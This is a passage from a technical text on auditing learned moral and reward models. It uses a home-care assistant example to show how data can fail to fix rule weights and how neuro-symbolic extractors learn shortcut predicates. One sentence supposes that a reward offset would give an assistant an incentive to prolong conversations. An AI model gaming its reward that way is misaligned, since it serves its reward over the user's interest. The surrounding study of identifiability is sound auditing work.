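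Part of the missing experiment would be easy, since fitting the home-care model by logistic regression already covers the simplest case of Markov logic. It is not yet known whether a differentiable learner could discover from people's judgements that consent cancels a promise rather than just weighing against it. The scenarios that Kwon and colleagues used would be a good starting point because they all concern when a rule has an exception, although 148 is a small number for learning both the exceptions and their weights.

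## Testing whether the data fix the weights

The hospital's four cases happened to have a single best set of weights, because some had Harm without Consent and others had Consent without Harm. Records from a deployed assistant may not include such cases. Different sets of weights can give the same answers because they differ only in scale, because two predicates always occur together, or because several rules reach the same conclusion.

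### Weights that differ only in scale

Multiplying the home-care weights of 2, 1 and 0.5 by ten doesn't change the behavior of an assistant that takes the action with the higher score, since 20 exceeds 10 just as 2 exceeds 1. Srinivasan, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *A taxonomy of weight learning methods for statistical relational learning*, prove more generally that in Markov logic and probabilistic soft logic, multiplying every rule weight by the same positive number never changes the model's best answer. In their example, two rules with weights (0.1, 0.1) give the same answers as with (1, 1), while (0.1, 0.0001) makes one rule a thousand times as heavy as the other. Ordinary distance is misleading here because (0.1, 0.1) is much closer to (0.1, 0.0001) than to (1, 1). Srinivasan and colleagues therefore compare the logarithms of the ratios between weights, and an auditor with two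 fits of the same model can do the same.

Probabilities in a log-linear model depend on the scale of the weights, as doubling them showed earlier. If the training data record that 73 people in 100 said "tell", the log-linear fit recovers the scale. If the data record only the majority verdict in each case, the fit keeps improving as the weights grow, so their reported size depends mostly on when training stopped.

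Disagreement among raters is therefore useful. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows the same for reward functions in general. Noisy comparisons reveal more than perfectly consistent ones because how often people pick the worse option shows how much worse it is. The result requires unlimited data and people whose errors follow the formula exactly.

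### When Harm and Consent always occur together

In the records described earlier, Harm and Consent are always both true or both false. If the judgements fit a weight of 1 on Promise and weights on Harm and Consent that sum to 2.5, every way of dividing the 2.5 between Harm and Consent fits equally well. The table gives the probability of telling the doctor under three of these divisions.

| What is true in the case | Harm 2, Consent 0.5 | Harm 0.5, Consent 2 | Harm 0, Consent 2.5 | In the training data? |
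|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm and Consent | 92% | 92% | 92% | Yes |
| Harm, Consent and Promise | 82% | 82% | 82% | Yes |
| Promise only | 27% | 27% | 27% | Yes |
| Harm and Promise | 73% | 38% | 27% | No |
| Consent and Promise | 38% | 73% | 82% | No |
| Harm only | 88% | 62% | 50% | No |
| Consent only | 62% | 88% | 92% | No |

The fourth row describes the patient with the heart medicine, who has not agreed to anything. For her, the three models' predictions range from probable disclosure to probable silence. Ten thousand more cases from the same assistant would not narrow that range, and neither would a test on held-out cases from the same records, which have the same gap. Even without the gap, good accuracy would be weak evidence about the weights, as the score for constant weights showed.

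Gradient descent always returns weights, even when the data don't determine them, so the problem is easy to miss. Because Harm and Consent are equal in every training case, their weights have equal gradients, and each step changes both by the same amount. The difference between them therefore stays at its starting value. If both start at zero, they finish at 1.25 each, and the probability for the patient with the heart medicine is 56 per cent. If Harm starts at 1 and Consent at 0, they finish at 1.75 and 0.75, and the probability is 68 per cent.

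Real predicates usually overlap without coinciding. *UltraFeedback* is a public collection of rated AI answers, and *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) uses it as the setting for a calculation about two qualities of an answer, such as truthfulness and following instructions. The comparisons that separate the two are those in which one answer is better on the first quality and worse on the second. If the differences between answers follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the share of such comparisons is

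1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π.

When the qualities are uncorrelated, half of all comparisons separate them. At a correlation of 0.9, only 14 per cent do, or about 29 in 200, so a few careless answers can shift the fitted weights considerably. At 0.99, under 5 per cent do, and although the weights are still identifiable in theory, a dataset of ordinary size provides little information about them.

### Several rules for one conclusion

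Redundant rules cause a similar ambiguity in learners that choose which rules to keep. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (Tiwari, Gray and colleagues, 2026) works through a template of three candidate rules that is easy to adapt to home care. Suppose the rules are "missed dose → Harm", "missed dose → Tell" and "Harm → Tell", and a patient has missed a dose. A learner can switch each rule on or off, which gives eight rule sets but only four different outcomes. Under three of the eight, the patient is in danger and the assistant should tell the doctor. In one of those three, the reason to tell is the danger, and in another it is the missed dose. These two give different results only for a patient who is in danger for some other reason, such as a fall.

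Tiwari and colleagues measured the effect on a larger scale with a simplified version of differentiable inductive logic programming. Their data have nothing to do with morality. They took 15 families of Renaissance Florence linked by 20 marriage ties, marked the Medici, and allowed the mark to spread along any tie whose rule is switched on. With a rule for each direction of each tie there are 40 rules and about 1.1 trillion rule sets, but only 4,104 different sets of marked families. Each rule has a weight w, and σ(w) measures how far the rule is switched on. When several rules could mark the same family, the learner combines them with a soft "or":

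truth value = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…,

where each s is a rule's σ(w) multiplied by the truth value of the family at the other end of the tie.

In one experiment, the researchers chose 20 target sets of marked families and trained the learner 30 times on each, from different random weights and with correct labels for every family. The learner recovered the right families in 99.8 per cent of the 600 runs, but the 30 runs for each target ended in 29 different rule sets on average. This is less surprising given that about 42 million rule sets produced a typical target. An auditor who saw only one run would see a list of rules that almost no other run ended in.

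Another experiment tested the printed rules under noise. The researchers flipped some labels, trained the soft learner, and kept the rules whose σ(w) exceeded one half. For comparison, a second learner did not use the rules and chose the set of marked families that matched the most labels out of all possible sets. The tree in the last two rows comes from a dictionary's hierarchy of 366 carnivore concepts, in which exactly one rule leads to each concept.

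| Data | Labels flipped | Examples | Error of soft predictions | Error of printed rules | Error when choosing among conclusions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florentine families | None | 150 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Florentine families | 10% | 150 | 0.0% | 5.4% | 0.0% |
| Florentine families | 20% | 150 | 1.6% | 13.8% | 1.6% |
| Florentine families | 20% | 300 | 0.0% | 5.0% | 0.0% |
| Carnivore tree | 20% | 1,000 | 13.3% | 13.3% | 13.1% |
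| Carnivore tree | 20% | 3,000 | 3.2% | 3.8% | 3.0% |

The soft model had learned the right conclusions in the Florentine network, but reading the rules off it introduced errors. Suppose "missed dose → Tell" and "Harm → Tell" each reach 0.4 for a patient to whom both apply. Together they give 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.64, so the soft model concludes that the doctor should be told. But neither rule exceeds one half, so the printed program omits both and doesn't reach that conclusion. Tiwari and colleagues found that nearly all the errors were of this kind, with 84 missing conclusions and 3 false ones. On the tree, where no two rules can contribute to the same conclusion, the gap between the soft model and the printed program almost vanished.

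The network is small and the learner leaves out much of the full method, so the percentages won't carry over to a moral model. The mechanism should, because moral vocabularies contain many different ways to derive the same conclusion. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017), the original paper on differentiable inductive logic programming, calculates the entropy of the learned shares to measure how "fuzzy" a solution is. This usual check shows whether one run has settled on a rule, but not whether another run would settle on the same one.

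### Sets of equally accurate models

Statisticians call this ambiguity the Rashomon effect, after the film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one killing. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, credits the idea to Leo Breiman (2001) and defines the Rashomon set as all models whose error on the data is within a small tolerance ε of the lowest achievable. When Harm and Consent always coincide, the set contains infinitely many models even if ε is zero.

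Moral judgements are likely to produce large sets of good models, because people's verdicts on dilemmas are noisy. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) cites proofs for specific cases that noisy processes tend to generate data with many good models. Breiman proposed combining the good models into one, but *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) objects that there may be many equally good combinations too. If one model gives Harm and Consent weights of (2, 0.5) and another gives them (0.5, 2), averaging the two gives (1.25, 1.25), which fits no better than either.

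Listing the whole set is practical only for simple models. In *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS*, Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) present a fast approximation for small decision trees that regularly recovers nearly all of the set. For rules, Ciaperoni, Xiao and Gionis (2024) argue in *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* that a representative sample, or an estimate of the set's size, is often enough. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) notes that exact methods for rules scale poorly with the tolerance and the number of candidate rules. For more complex models, it recommends refitting on resampled data, although this usually finds only part of the set.

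The training data can also fail to determine an opaque reward model, so these results are not a reason to prefer one. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports on ten scoring layers trained on the same comparisons on top of one small Gemma model. The variance of their scores for the same answer ranged from 3 to 14, and the scores differed by more than a constant.

### When ambiguity in a reward is harmless

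A set of equally good weights matters only if its members differ in something that somebody needs to know. Skalse and colleagues make this precise for reward functions. A reward is partially identifiable when the data narrow it down to a group of candidates but no further. Let f(R) be the data that a reward R would produce, given unlimited observations, and let g(R) be whatever the user wants to compute from it, such as the best course of action. The ambiguity is harmless if, for any two rewards,

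f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

For the home-care model, f gives the share of people who say "tell" in each training case. If g is the decision for patients who are in danger and have consented, every way of dividing the 2.5 gives the same result, so it doesn't matter which is right. The condition fails if g covers patients who refuse consent, or if g is the weight on Harm itself.

A seemingly harmless ambiguity in the rewards can also affect behaviour. Adding a constant to every reward does not change any comparison between clips of equal length, but *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that it can change the best behaviour in tasks that end on success or failure. An assistant that earned an extra point for each exchange, for example, would have a reason to prolong the conversation.

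The problem gets worse in a new setting. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of data sources, a reward that fits perfectly in one environment can be almost arbitrary wherever another environment works differently. The proof relies on rewards that depend on what happens after an action, so it doesn't apply directly to a sum of three named reasons. The table of home-care probabilities shows a milder form of the problem, since models with matching predictions for every past patient give different predictions for the first one who says no.

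The judgements themselves may mix values with habits. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) models a rater's choice as depending on the difference in value between two options, on how much attention the rater pays to it, and on a default leaning towards one option. In log-odds,

observed preference = attention × difference in value + default.

When 73 per cent of raters say "tell", the log-odds are about 1. With full attention, a value difference of 1 and no default would explain this, but so would a value difference of 3 and a default of −2 that reflects raters' reluctance to disclose. The paper proves that if each pair of options can have its own default, any values can explain the data, and that neither more comparisons of the same sort nor a prior over rewards is enough on its own to determine the values. This is a worst case, but a designer who assumes the same default throughout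 can estimate it from cases where no reason applies, such as the dull weekend.

### Refitting, removing and adding

An auditor can begin by refitting the model from many starting points. In a log-linear model with identifiable weights, every run reaches the same answer, so different answers show that the data don't fix the weights, as with Harm and Consent. The auditor should first switch off any penalty on large weights. Even a tiny penalty on squared weights brings every run to 1.25 for both rules, and the runs would then agree because of the penalty.

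Refitting on resampled data measures a different uncertainty, which comes from having asked a limited number of people. If all 400 answers to the hospital's four cases are treated as independent, 95 per cent of refits would put Harm between about 1.6 and 2.4, Promise between 0.6 and 1.4, and Consent between 0.1 and 0.9. But the same 100 people judged every case, so the auditor should resample people, keeping each person's four answers together, which may change the ranges.

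Separate ranges can mislead when weights move together. Refits with a high weight on Harm tend to have a high weight on Promise too, so Harm's lead over Promise stays between about 0.6 and 1.4, which puts the probability of telling at 65 to 80 per cent. A committee that saw only the separate ranges for the two weights might conclude that the lead could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8. *Variable Importance Clouds* (2019) recommends reporting jointly how much each good model relies on all its variables.

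A range computed from a single dataset is also unstable. In an example from *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* (2023), good models' reliance on a variable ran from −0.1 to 0.33 in one resample, so some of them could do without it. In another resample, it ran from 0.33 to 0.36, so every good model seemed to need the variable. The auditor should therefore find the range across good models within each resample and report how much it varies between resamples.

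The ranges may be very wide for weights fitted to one person at a time. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) randomly split each participant's conversations with AI systems in half and estimated from each half the weight the participant gave to features such as answer length. The two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.021. The paper says values this low are expected with so little data per person, even if people do have stable differences. Participants' reported reasons were much more repeatable, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.76, but people can repeat an inaccurate account of themselves.

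Random refits may still miss a rival that fits equally well, so it helps to look for one deliberately. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017) trains a model, finds the inputs it relies on most, and penalises the next model for using them. An expert then chooses among models that are accurate for different reasons. In the home-care model, the auditor could hold the weight on Harm at zero and refit. If the fit is as good as before, the judgements provide no evidence that harm counts.

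Removing rules one at a time doesn't show whether they matter when they overlap. Without Harm → Tell, the weight on Consent rises to 2.5 and the fit doesn't get worse, and the same happens to the weight on Harm without Consent → Tell. Each rule looks dispensable, but a model without both would fit badly, so the auditor also has to remove overlapping rules in pairs. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) removed irrelevant inputs from simulated robot tasks and found that this generally improved the learned reward. It didn't help in a feeding task, where the misleading correlation involved an input that mattered. If the list of rules is long, some may also seem important by chance because the auditor has run so many tests, a risk described in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024).

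New cases can close the gap these checks find. The hospital could write a case with Harm and Promise but no Consent and show it to 20 people. Under the three divisions in the table, about 15, 8 and 5 of them would answer "tell", so their answers would usually separate the first division from the other two. Adding a third option can help where more two-option questions would not. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that choices between two options can never show whether people's valuations of the options rise and fall together, so it uses choices among three. A home-care survey could add "urge the patient to tell her doctor herself" as a third option.

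Sometimes nobody can collect the missing cases, or the rules are so redundant that no list of them is stable. The auditor can then examine verdicts instead of weights, by running the cases that matter through every model that fits the data and noting where the models disagree. In the table, the models agree on the three kinds of case that occurred in training and disagree on the other four. A hospital could let the assistant act on the first three kinds and send the other four to a nurse. Similarly, an auditor of the Florentine learner would check which families it marks and ignore the printed rules.

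### Whether a simpler model settles the matter

Many researchers would reply that the ambiguity comes from allowing too many rules. The carnivore tree supports this view, since the printed rules were reliable once each conclusion had a single route. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) argues more generally that if many models fit well, some are probably simple, so a designer can insist on simplicity with little loss of accuracy. A committee can also check a short list of rules more thoroughly than a long one.

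The argument shows that good simple models exist, but there can be more than one, and the paper's own illustration has at least four. In the home-care example, a designer who wants as few rules as possible can combine the rule about the promise with either Harm → Tell or Consent → Tell, each of which would have a weight of 2.5. Both models fit perfectly. For an endangered patient who has not consented, the model with the Harm rule gives an 82 per cent chance of telling and the model with the Consent rule gives 27 per cent. Short lists of principles in ordinary language have a related weakness. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of reaching a decision from the same list, a language model's overall judgement and a majority vote of the principles, and found that they agreed only 73 per cent of the time.

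A prior, which rates how plausible each model is before any data arrive, does produce a single answer, but Tiwari and colleagues show that a wrong prior can lead to more mistakes. On the Florentine network with 10 per cent of labels flipped, they counted how many more mistakes a learner made over 300 predictions than the best fixed set of conclusions. A learner that began by treating all rule sets as equally likely made 17.8 extra mistakes when random rules had generated the truth, but 25.0 when the researchers drew the truth evenly from the possible conclusions. A learner that treated all conclusions as equally likely made 21.6 in both cases. On the carnivore tree, with 3,000 predictions, the first learner made 81 and 401 extra mistakes in those two cases, and the second made 356 and 363.

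Some of these assumptions can be tested. If consent cancels a promise, people should say "tell" equally often with and without the promise when the patient has consented. In the home-care data they say it 82 per cent of the time with the promise and 92 per cent without it, so a model that assumed cancellation would fit poorly. But if a designer set the weight on Consent to zero and kept the sum, no pattern in the same data could contradict that choice, because the weight on Harm would change to make up the difference.

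Skalse and colleagues note that reward-learning researchers often add assumptions until only one reward remains. They prefer to describe the ambiguity left under each set of assumptions. Describing the ambiguity is better for a moral model, because an assumption can itself be a moral position. There may be a good reason to assume that consent gives the assistant no reason to speak, and a hospital is entitled to make that assumption. Whoever documents the model should then say that the weight of 2.5 on Harm depends on it, and that a weight of zero would have fitted the raters' judgements equally well.

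## Testing whether the predicates mean what their names say

The checks on the weights all assumed that the extractor marks Harm as true exactly when silence risks serious harm. That assumption is least safe when the extractor learns from verdicts alone, without labels for the predicates, as in DeepProbLog's digit demonstration. Training then rewards any interpretation of the predicates that leads to the right verdict.

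### Right answers from wrong predicates

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) explains reasoning shortcuts with a self-driving car. The car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and people label dashcam images only with "stop" or "go". Suppose the extractor reports a red light whenever there is a pedestrian. The car still stops for every pedestrian, so training never corrects the mistake. If an engineer then reuses the extractor in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency, the ambulance drives on with people in the road.

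To define the fault exactly, let g be the true values of the predicates in a case, α(g) the values that the extractor reports, and β* the correct rules. A reasoning shortcut is an α that differs from the truth for some g and yet satisfies

β*(α(g)) = β*(g) for every combination g in the training data.

Two predicates have four combinations, three of which mean "stop" and one "go". An extractor can report any of the three "stop" combinations in place of any other, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings that fit perfectly, the correct one and 26 shortcuts.

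Marconato, Teso and colleagues were the first to analyze the problem systematically, in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023). They found that the number of shortcuts depends on the rules, the combinations of predicates in the training data, the training objective, and how freely the extractor can map inputs to predicates.

More images would not rule out any of the 26 shortcuts, because all of them give the right answer on every possible image. In general, if the rules give the same verdict for several combinations and the extractor is flexible enough, verdicts cannot determine the extractor even with unlimited data. New data help only when they contain combinations for which the possible readings lead to different verdicts. Suppose a model learns digits from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4, 5, 3 and 2 as 3, 6, 1 and 4 and still get both sums right.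 Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct reading.

### When the model learns the weights too

Fixed weights give some protection. Suppose the hospital had set the home-care weights at 2 for Harm, 1 for Promise and 0.5 for Consent, and trained only the extractor. An extractor that swapped Harm and Consent would predict 62 "tell" answers in the harm-only case, where people gave 88, and training would correct it. But a learner that also fits the weights can swap them to match:

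P(Tell) = σ( 0.5·Harm − 1·Promise + 2·Consent ).

"Harm" is now true when the patient has agreed to disclosure, and "Consent" is true when she is in danger. The predictions are the same as before for all eight combinations of facts. The auditor sees a weight of 0.5 for Harm and 2 for Consent, and concludes that people care more about permission than about danger, when the reverse is true.

A new kind of case could separate the rival weights when Harm and Consent always occurred together in the records, but no verdict can separate these two models, because they differ only in what the names refer to. The misleading names do damage when somebody acts on them. If a committee found the list odd and exchanged the two weights by hand, the list would look right, but the probability of telling the doctor about the patient with the heart medicine would fall from 73 to 38 per cent.

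Under ideal conditions, only the names can be wrong. Suppose people judge all eight combinations of predicates, their answers follow the formula exactly, and the extractor gives firm yes-or-no answers. The combinations then have eight different log-odds, from −1 to 2.5, and a formula without a constant can produce them only with weights of 2, −1 and 0.5 in some order. There are six ways to assign the names to these weights, or two if the designer requires Promise to count against telling and the other predicates in favour.

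A worse failure is possible if the data record only the majority verdict. The extractor could mark "Harm" as true in exactly the cases where most people would say "tell", and never use the other predicates. With a large weight on "Harm" and a negative constant, the model would fit every verdict. The committee would read a sensible rule, Harm → Tell, but the neural network would already have determined the verdict when it assigned a value to "Harm".

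*Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (Bortolotti, Marconato et al., 2025) calls failures of this sort joint reasoning shortcuts. In its example, a model must predict whether the sum of two handwritten digits is odd, and the training pairs are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. The model can map each even digit to 0 and each odd digit to 1, then subtract the second value from the first. This gives the correct answers for the training pairs (0, 0 and 1), but for an even digit followed by an odd one it gives −1 instead of 1.

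They define a model as having the intended meaning if its predicates match the true ones, except for reordering and reversible recoding, and its rules undo those changes. Any other model that fits perfectly is a joint shortcut. The swap of Harm and Consent passes this test because the definition treats learned predicates as unnamed until someone matches them to names. But a model offered for audit already has names attached to its predicates, so the swap has to count as a fault.

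Learning the rules greatly increases the number of possible shortcuts. For the odd-or-even task with digits from 0 to 4, Bortolotti and colleagues count 64 when the rules are fixed and about 100,000 when the model learns them.

They also prove when a perfect fit guarantees the intended meaning. The input must determine the true predicates, the predicates must determine the answer, and spreading probability over combinations of predicates that lead to different answers must never increase the rule layer's confidence in an answer. Under these conditions, if no joint shortcut exists with firm yes-or-no predicates, none exists at all. Moral data rarely meet the first two conditions. A conversation may leave it unclear whether a patient is in danger, and when 73 people in 100 say "tell", the predicates don't determine the answer. The theorem therefore helps identify what can go wrong in a moral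 model, but it doesn't guarantee that the model's predicates have their intended meanings.

### Good answers, poor predicates

Bortolotti and colleagues tested several systems on three tasks. The table compares DeepProbLog, which had the correct rules from the start, with a concept bottleneck network, which learns both its predicates and the rule layer above them. Neither had labels for the predicates. All scores are F1. The last column shows how well the learned rules perform on the true predicates.

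| Task | System | Answers | Predicates | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of two digits | DeepProbLog | 0.98 | 0.99 | Given |
| Sum of two digits | Concept bottleneck | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Whether the sum is odd | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.43 | Given |
| Whether the sum is odd | Concept bottleneck | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.54 |
| Class of a scene with 2 to 4 objects | DeepProbLog | 0.99 | 0.25 | Given |
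| Class of a scene with 2 to 4 objects | Concept bottleneck | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.01 |

The first task provably has no shortcuts, and both systems learned it properly. On the other two tasks, they still answered well but learned poor predicates, even with correct rules. They tended to merge distinct digits or objects into a few predicates, since these were enough to get the answers right. A moral verdict of "tell" or "keep silent" is more like "odd or even" than like a sum, because many different situations lead to the same answer.

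In another experiment, the researchers trained the concept bottleneck network on the three kinds of pair described above and tested it on the missing kind, an even digit followed by an odd one. They varied whether they also gave the network labels for the predicates, and whether they trained its rule layer on true predicates with their correct answers.

| Extra training | Answers on familiar pairs | Answers on unfamiliar pairs | Rules on unfamiliar pairs |
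|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.47 |
| Practice for the rules | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| Labels for the predicates | 0.97 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.69 |

An auditor who tested only familiar pairs would slightly prefer the two versions that failed almost completely on unfamiliar ones. Even with full labelling of the predicates, the rule layer learned a rule that worked only on the training combinations.

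Bortolotti and colleagues tried three common remedies: requiring the predicates to retain enough information to reconstruct the image, encouraging the network to use all its predicates evenly, and contrastive learning, which trains a network to give altered copies of an image the same predicates and different images different ones. None of them, alone or combined, made the predicates or rules more accurate. Contrastive learning did keep the network from merging digits, but a network with distinct predicates can still attach them to the wrong things.

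### Symmetries in the rules

If the rules are fixed, a designer can look for shortcuts before training anything. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) does this by counting the ways to assign meanings to the extractor's outputs without breaking any rule. If there is more than one, shortcuts exist, and the extra assignments come largely from symmetries. For example, if the only constraints on four digits are that the first and fourth add up to 3 and so do the second and third, there are eight ways to assign them the values 0 to 3, using each value once, and seven are wrong.

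One way to test whether the rules fix the predicates' meanings is to exchange two meanings at a time and check that each exchange breaks a rule. Takemura and colleagues prove that passing this test is necessary but not sufficient. For example, suppose three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2, and each must be one more than the output before it, counting 0 as the number after 2. Exchanging any two values breaks a rule, but replacing 0 with 1, 1 with 2 and 2 with 0 does not.

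Their program checks whether a set of rules allows alternative meanings, or shortcuts, for the predicates. It stopped within about half a second even on the largest tasks, but on a driving task with 21 predicates it reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts. A second program removes shortcuts by fixing the meaning of one predicate at a time. For the driving task it had to fix all 21, so in effect the driving rules did not help settle what the predicates meant. However, the researchers represented the task with only a few synthetic examples, and a full dataset might rule out some of the shortcuts.

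The analysis assumes known rules, so it doesn't cover learned weights, but the idea of symmetry explains the home-care swap. In the additive formula, Harm and Consent are both reasons to tell, and only their weights distinguish them. In the undercutting formula, consent cancels the promise instead, so the two play different parts. With a weight of 1 on Harm, this formula gives a 73 per cent chance of telling when harm is the only consideration. If the extractor swapped the two predicates, the formula would give 50 per cent whatever the weights, because consent has no effect without a promise. The judgements would therefore expose the swap. But they can't show whether the extractor reports Consent correctly when there is no promise, since Consent then makes no difference to the verdict.

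### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the predicates. For Harm, this might mean paying clinicians to read conversations, which quickly becomes expensive if the labels must cover every combination of predicate values. Twenty-one yes-or-no predicates have about two million combinations, and a flexible extractor can be right on the labelled ones and wrong on the rest. Takemura and colleagues show that well-chosen questions can keep the number of labels low when the rules are fixed. In the puzzle with eight solutions, two labels are enough to find the right one, because the first eliminates six and the second decides between the remaining two.

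Another approach is to anchor each predicate with a few examples. Andolfi and Giunchiglia did this in a 2025 paper called *Right for the Right Reasons*, which shares its title with the 2017 work on finding rival models. Their network turns each input into a point in space and averages the points for a predicate's labelled examples to get its prototype. A new input then receives

P(predicate c) = e^(−d_c) / (sum of e^(−d) over the alternatives),

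where d is the squared distance to each prototype. A conversation at a squared distance of 1 from the "harm" prototype and 3 from the "no harm" prototype would get 0.88 for Harm. Training moves the points to satisfy the rules, but the prototypes keep pulling similar inputs together.

With one labelled image per digit, DeepProbLog's F1 for the predicates rose from 0.04 to 0.96 on a task about sums of digits. Pretraining an ordinary network on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, reached only 0.55. On a task about coloured shapes, prototypes raised the score from 0.25 to 0.94, but pretraining did nearly as well at 0.91. Results fell when some predicates had no example. In the shapes task, the score dropped to 0.65 when one predicate lacked an example and to 0.42 when two did.

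*Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method. If two digits are labelled only with their sum, 10, they could be any of nine pairs from (1, 9) to (9, 1). The system lists these possibilities, gives more weight to those that look like the labelled examples, and trains the network towards the weighted list. The same training objective works for every task. Accuracy on individual digits was 96 per cent for sums and 99 per cent for small sudoku boards, compared with 27 and 32 per cent for an earlier method that searches the possibilities without labelled examples.

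These results are impressive, but digits are an easy case because one handwritten 4 looks much like another. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 real dashcam images with all 21 predicates, F1 rose only from 0.08 to 0.16. Harm is probably more like the driving case. A missed heart pill, a fall and a threatening relative are all dangerous, but descriptions of them have little in common, so a single example is unlikely to fix the predicate's meaning. Both papers also kept the rules fixed, so neither shows that prototypes prevent joint shortcuts.

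Training on several tasks can help, because a wrong reading that fits one task may not fit another, but the choice of tasks matters. Marconato and colleagues return to the two sums, 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, and show that also asking whether the first digit is larger still leaves a shortcut. They recommend asking for the product as well as the sum, and state that only the correct reading fits both. But reading 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, and swapping 2 and 3 in the same way, changes neither the sums nor the products. Asking all three questions would leave only the correct reading.

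For home care, a natural second task is deciding whether the assistant may tell the patient's daughter, if hospital policy makes this depend on consent alone. An extractor that swapped Harm and Consent would get this decision wrong. But the hospital has to write the rule for the second task itself. If the model learned that rule too, it could learn that "Harm" permits telling the daughter, and its verdicts would again be correct. The auditor would at least see a rule strange enough to investigate.

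If no remedy is practical, a model can output its uncertainty about what the predicates mean. The bears method trains 5 to 10 extractors, pushes them towards different interpretations of the predicates, and averages their outputs. In the driving case, one extractor might label pedestrians as red lights and another might label red lights as pedestrians. The average is then uncertain about both predicates but remains confident about green lights, which every extractor identifies the same way. People can focus their labelling on the uncertain predicates. A single extractor usually doesn't reveal this uncertainty, partly because most designs treat the predicates as independent. Suppose exactly one of Harm and Consent is true and nothing shows which. Giving each an independent probability of 0.5 assigns a probability of 0.25 to both being true and 0.25 to neither being true, though both cases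 are impossible.

This approach also works less well when the model learns its rules. Bortolotti and colleagues adapted bears by training several extractors with one shared rule layer, and on the odd-or-even task this version scored 0.99 for answers, 0.30 for predicates and 0.36 for rules. A shared layer would miss the home-care swap. With the weights already at 2 and 0.5, a second extractor that swapped Harm and Consent would predict badly, so training would push all the extractors towards the same reading, even if it was wrong. The swap can show up as disagreement only if each extractor has its own rule weights.

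### When a language model supplies the predicates

Most of these experiments started with networks that had not been trained to recognize digits or pedestrians. A home-care designer would more likely ask a language model, "Would keeping this secret put the patient at risk of serious harm?" The question's wording guides the answer, and if the language model stays fixed while the learner fits the weights, the verdicts cannot change what Harm means. This makes a complete swap of Harm and Consent unlikely. Fine-tuning the language model on the verdicts would bring back the original problem, because training could again reward a false reading that improved the predictions.

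Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to help much as labelled predicates and multiple tasks do, but they urge caution because vision-language models have been found to misidentify basic visual concepts. In a related failure called symbol hallucination, a language model that writes both the symbols and a program to reason with them can reach high accuracy even when the symbols don't match the input.

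A language model can still make subtler errors when it answers a written question. It might count a patient's distress as danger, treat a reluctant "I suppose so" as consent, or set the threshold for "serious" lower than a doctor would. It might also answer "yes" to the question about harm because the whole conversation suggests that the doctor ought to know, in which case the predicate would depend on the verdict it is supposed to help determine. Designers therefore need to compare the model's answers with human labels, and overall accuracy is a poor measure for this. Suppose clinicians label 200 conversations and find serious danger in 20. An extractor that always answers "no" is 90 per cent accurate. One that finds 16 of the 20 and raises nine false alarms is more useful, but its accuracy is only slightly higher, at 93.5 per cent. The auditor should report that it missed four of the 20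 dangerous cases and that, with so few cases, its true detection rate could plausibly lie anywhere from 58 to 92 per cent.

Extractor errors also distort the weights. Suppose harm is the only possible consideration and half the patients are in danger. People say "tell" for 88 per cent of the endangered patients and 50 per cent of the others, which corresponds to a weight of 2. If the extractor is wrong about one patient in five in each group, people say "tell" in 80 per cent of the cases it marks as harmful and 58 per cent of the rest. The fitted weight falls to about 1.1, and a reader would conclude that people care about danger about half as much as they actually do.

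The labellers need a definition, and they may disagree even when they have one. If two clinicians agree on Consent in only 80 per cent of conversations, the hospital should tighten the definition before attributing errors to the extractor. Clinicians can say whether the patient was in danger, but raters judge by what they believe, as with the repair costs in the study by Kwon and colleagues. The auditor should therefore ask the raters about the facts too.

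### A checking procedure

An auditor of the home-care model could proceed as follows.

1. Search for rival readings on paper. For each pair of predicates, ask whether exchanging them, and their weights if the model learned them, would leave every verdict the same. Then try longer rotations, and readings that merge two predicates into one. Three predicates have only eight combinations, so this takes minutes. A longer list of fixed rules calls for a program like that of Takemura and colleagues.

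2. Write a definition of each predicate and ask two clinicians to label a set of conversations without seeing the verdicts or the extractor's output. Include cases that pull the likely confusions apart: a calm patient in mortal danger, a distressed patient with a trivial secret, an endangered patient who refuses disclosure, and a safe patient who agrees to it.

3. Compare the extractor with the labels one predicate at a time, counting misses and false alarms separately. Compare each output with the labels for the other predicates too. If the extractor's "Harm" matches the clinicians' Consent better than their Harm, the names are probably swapped.

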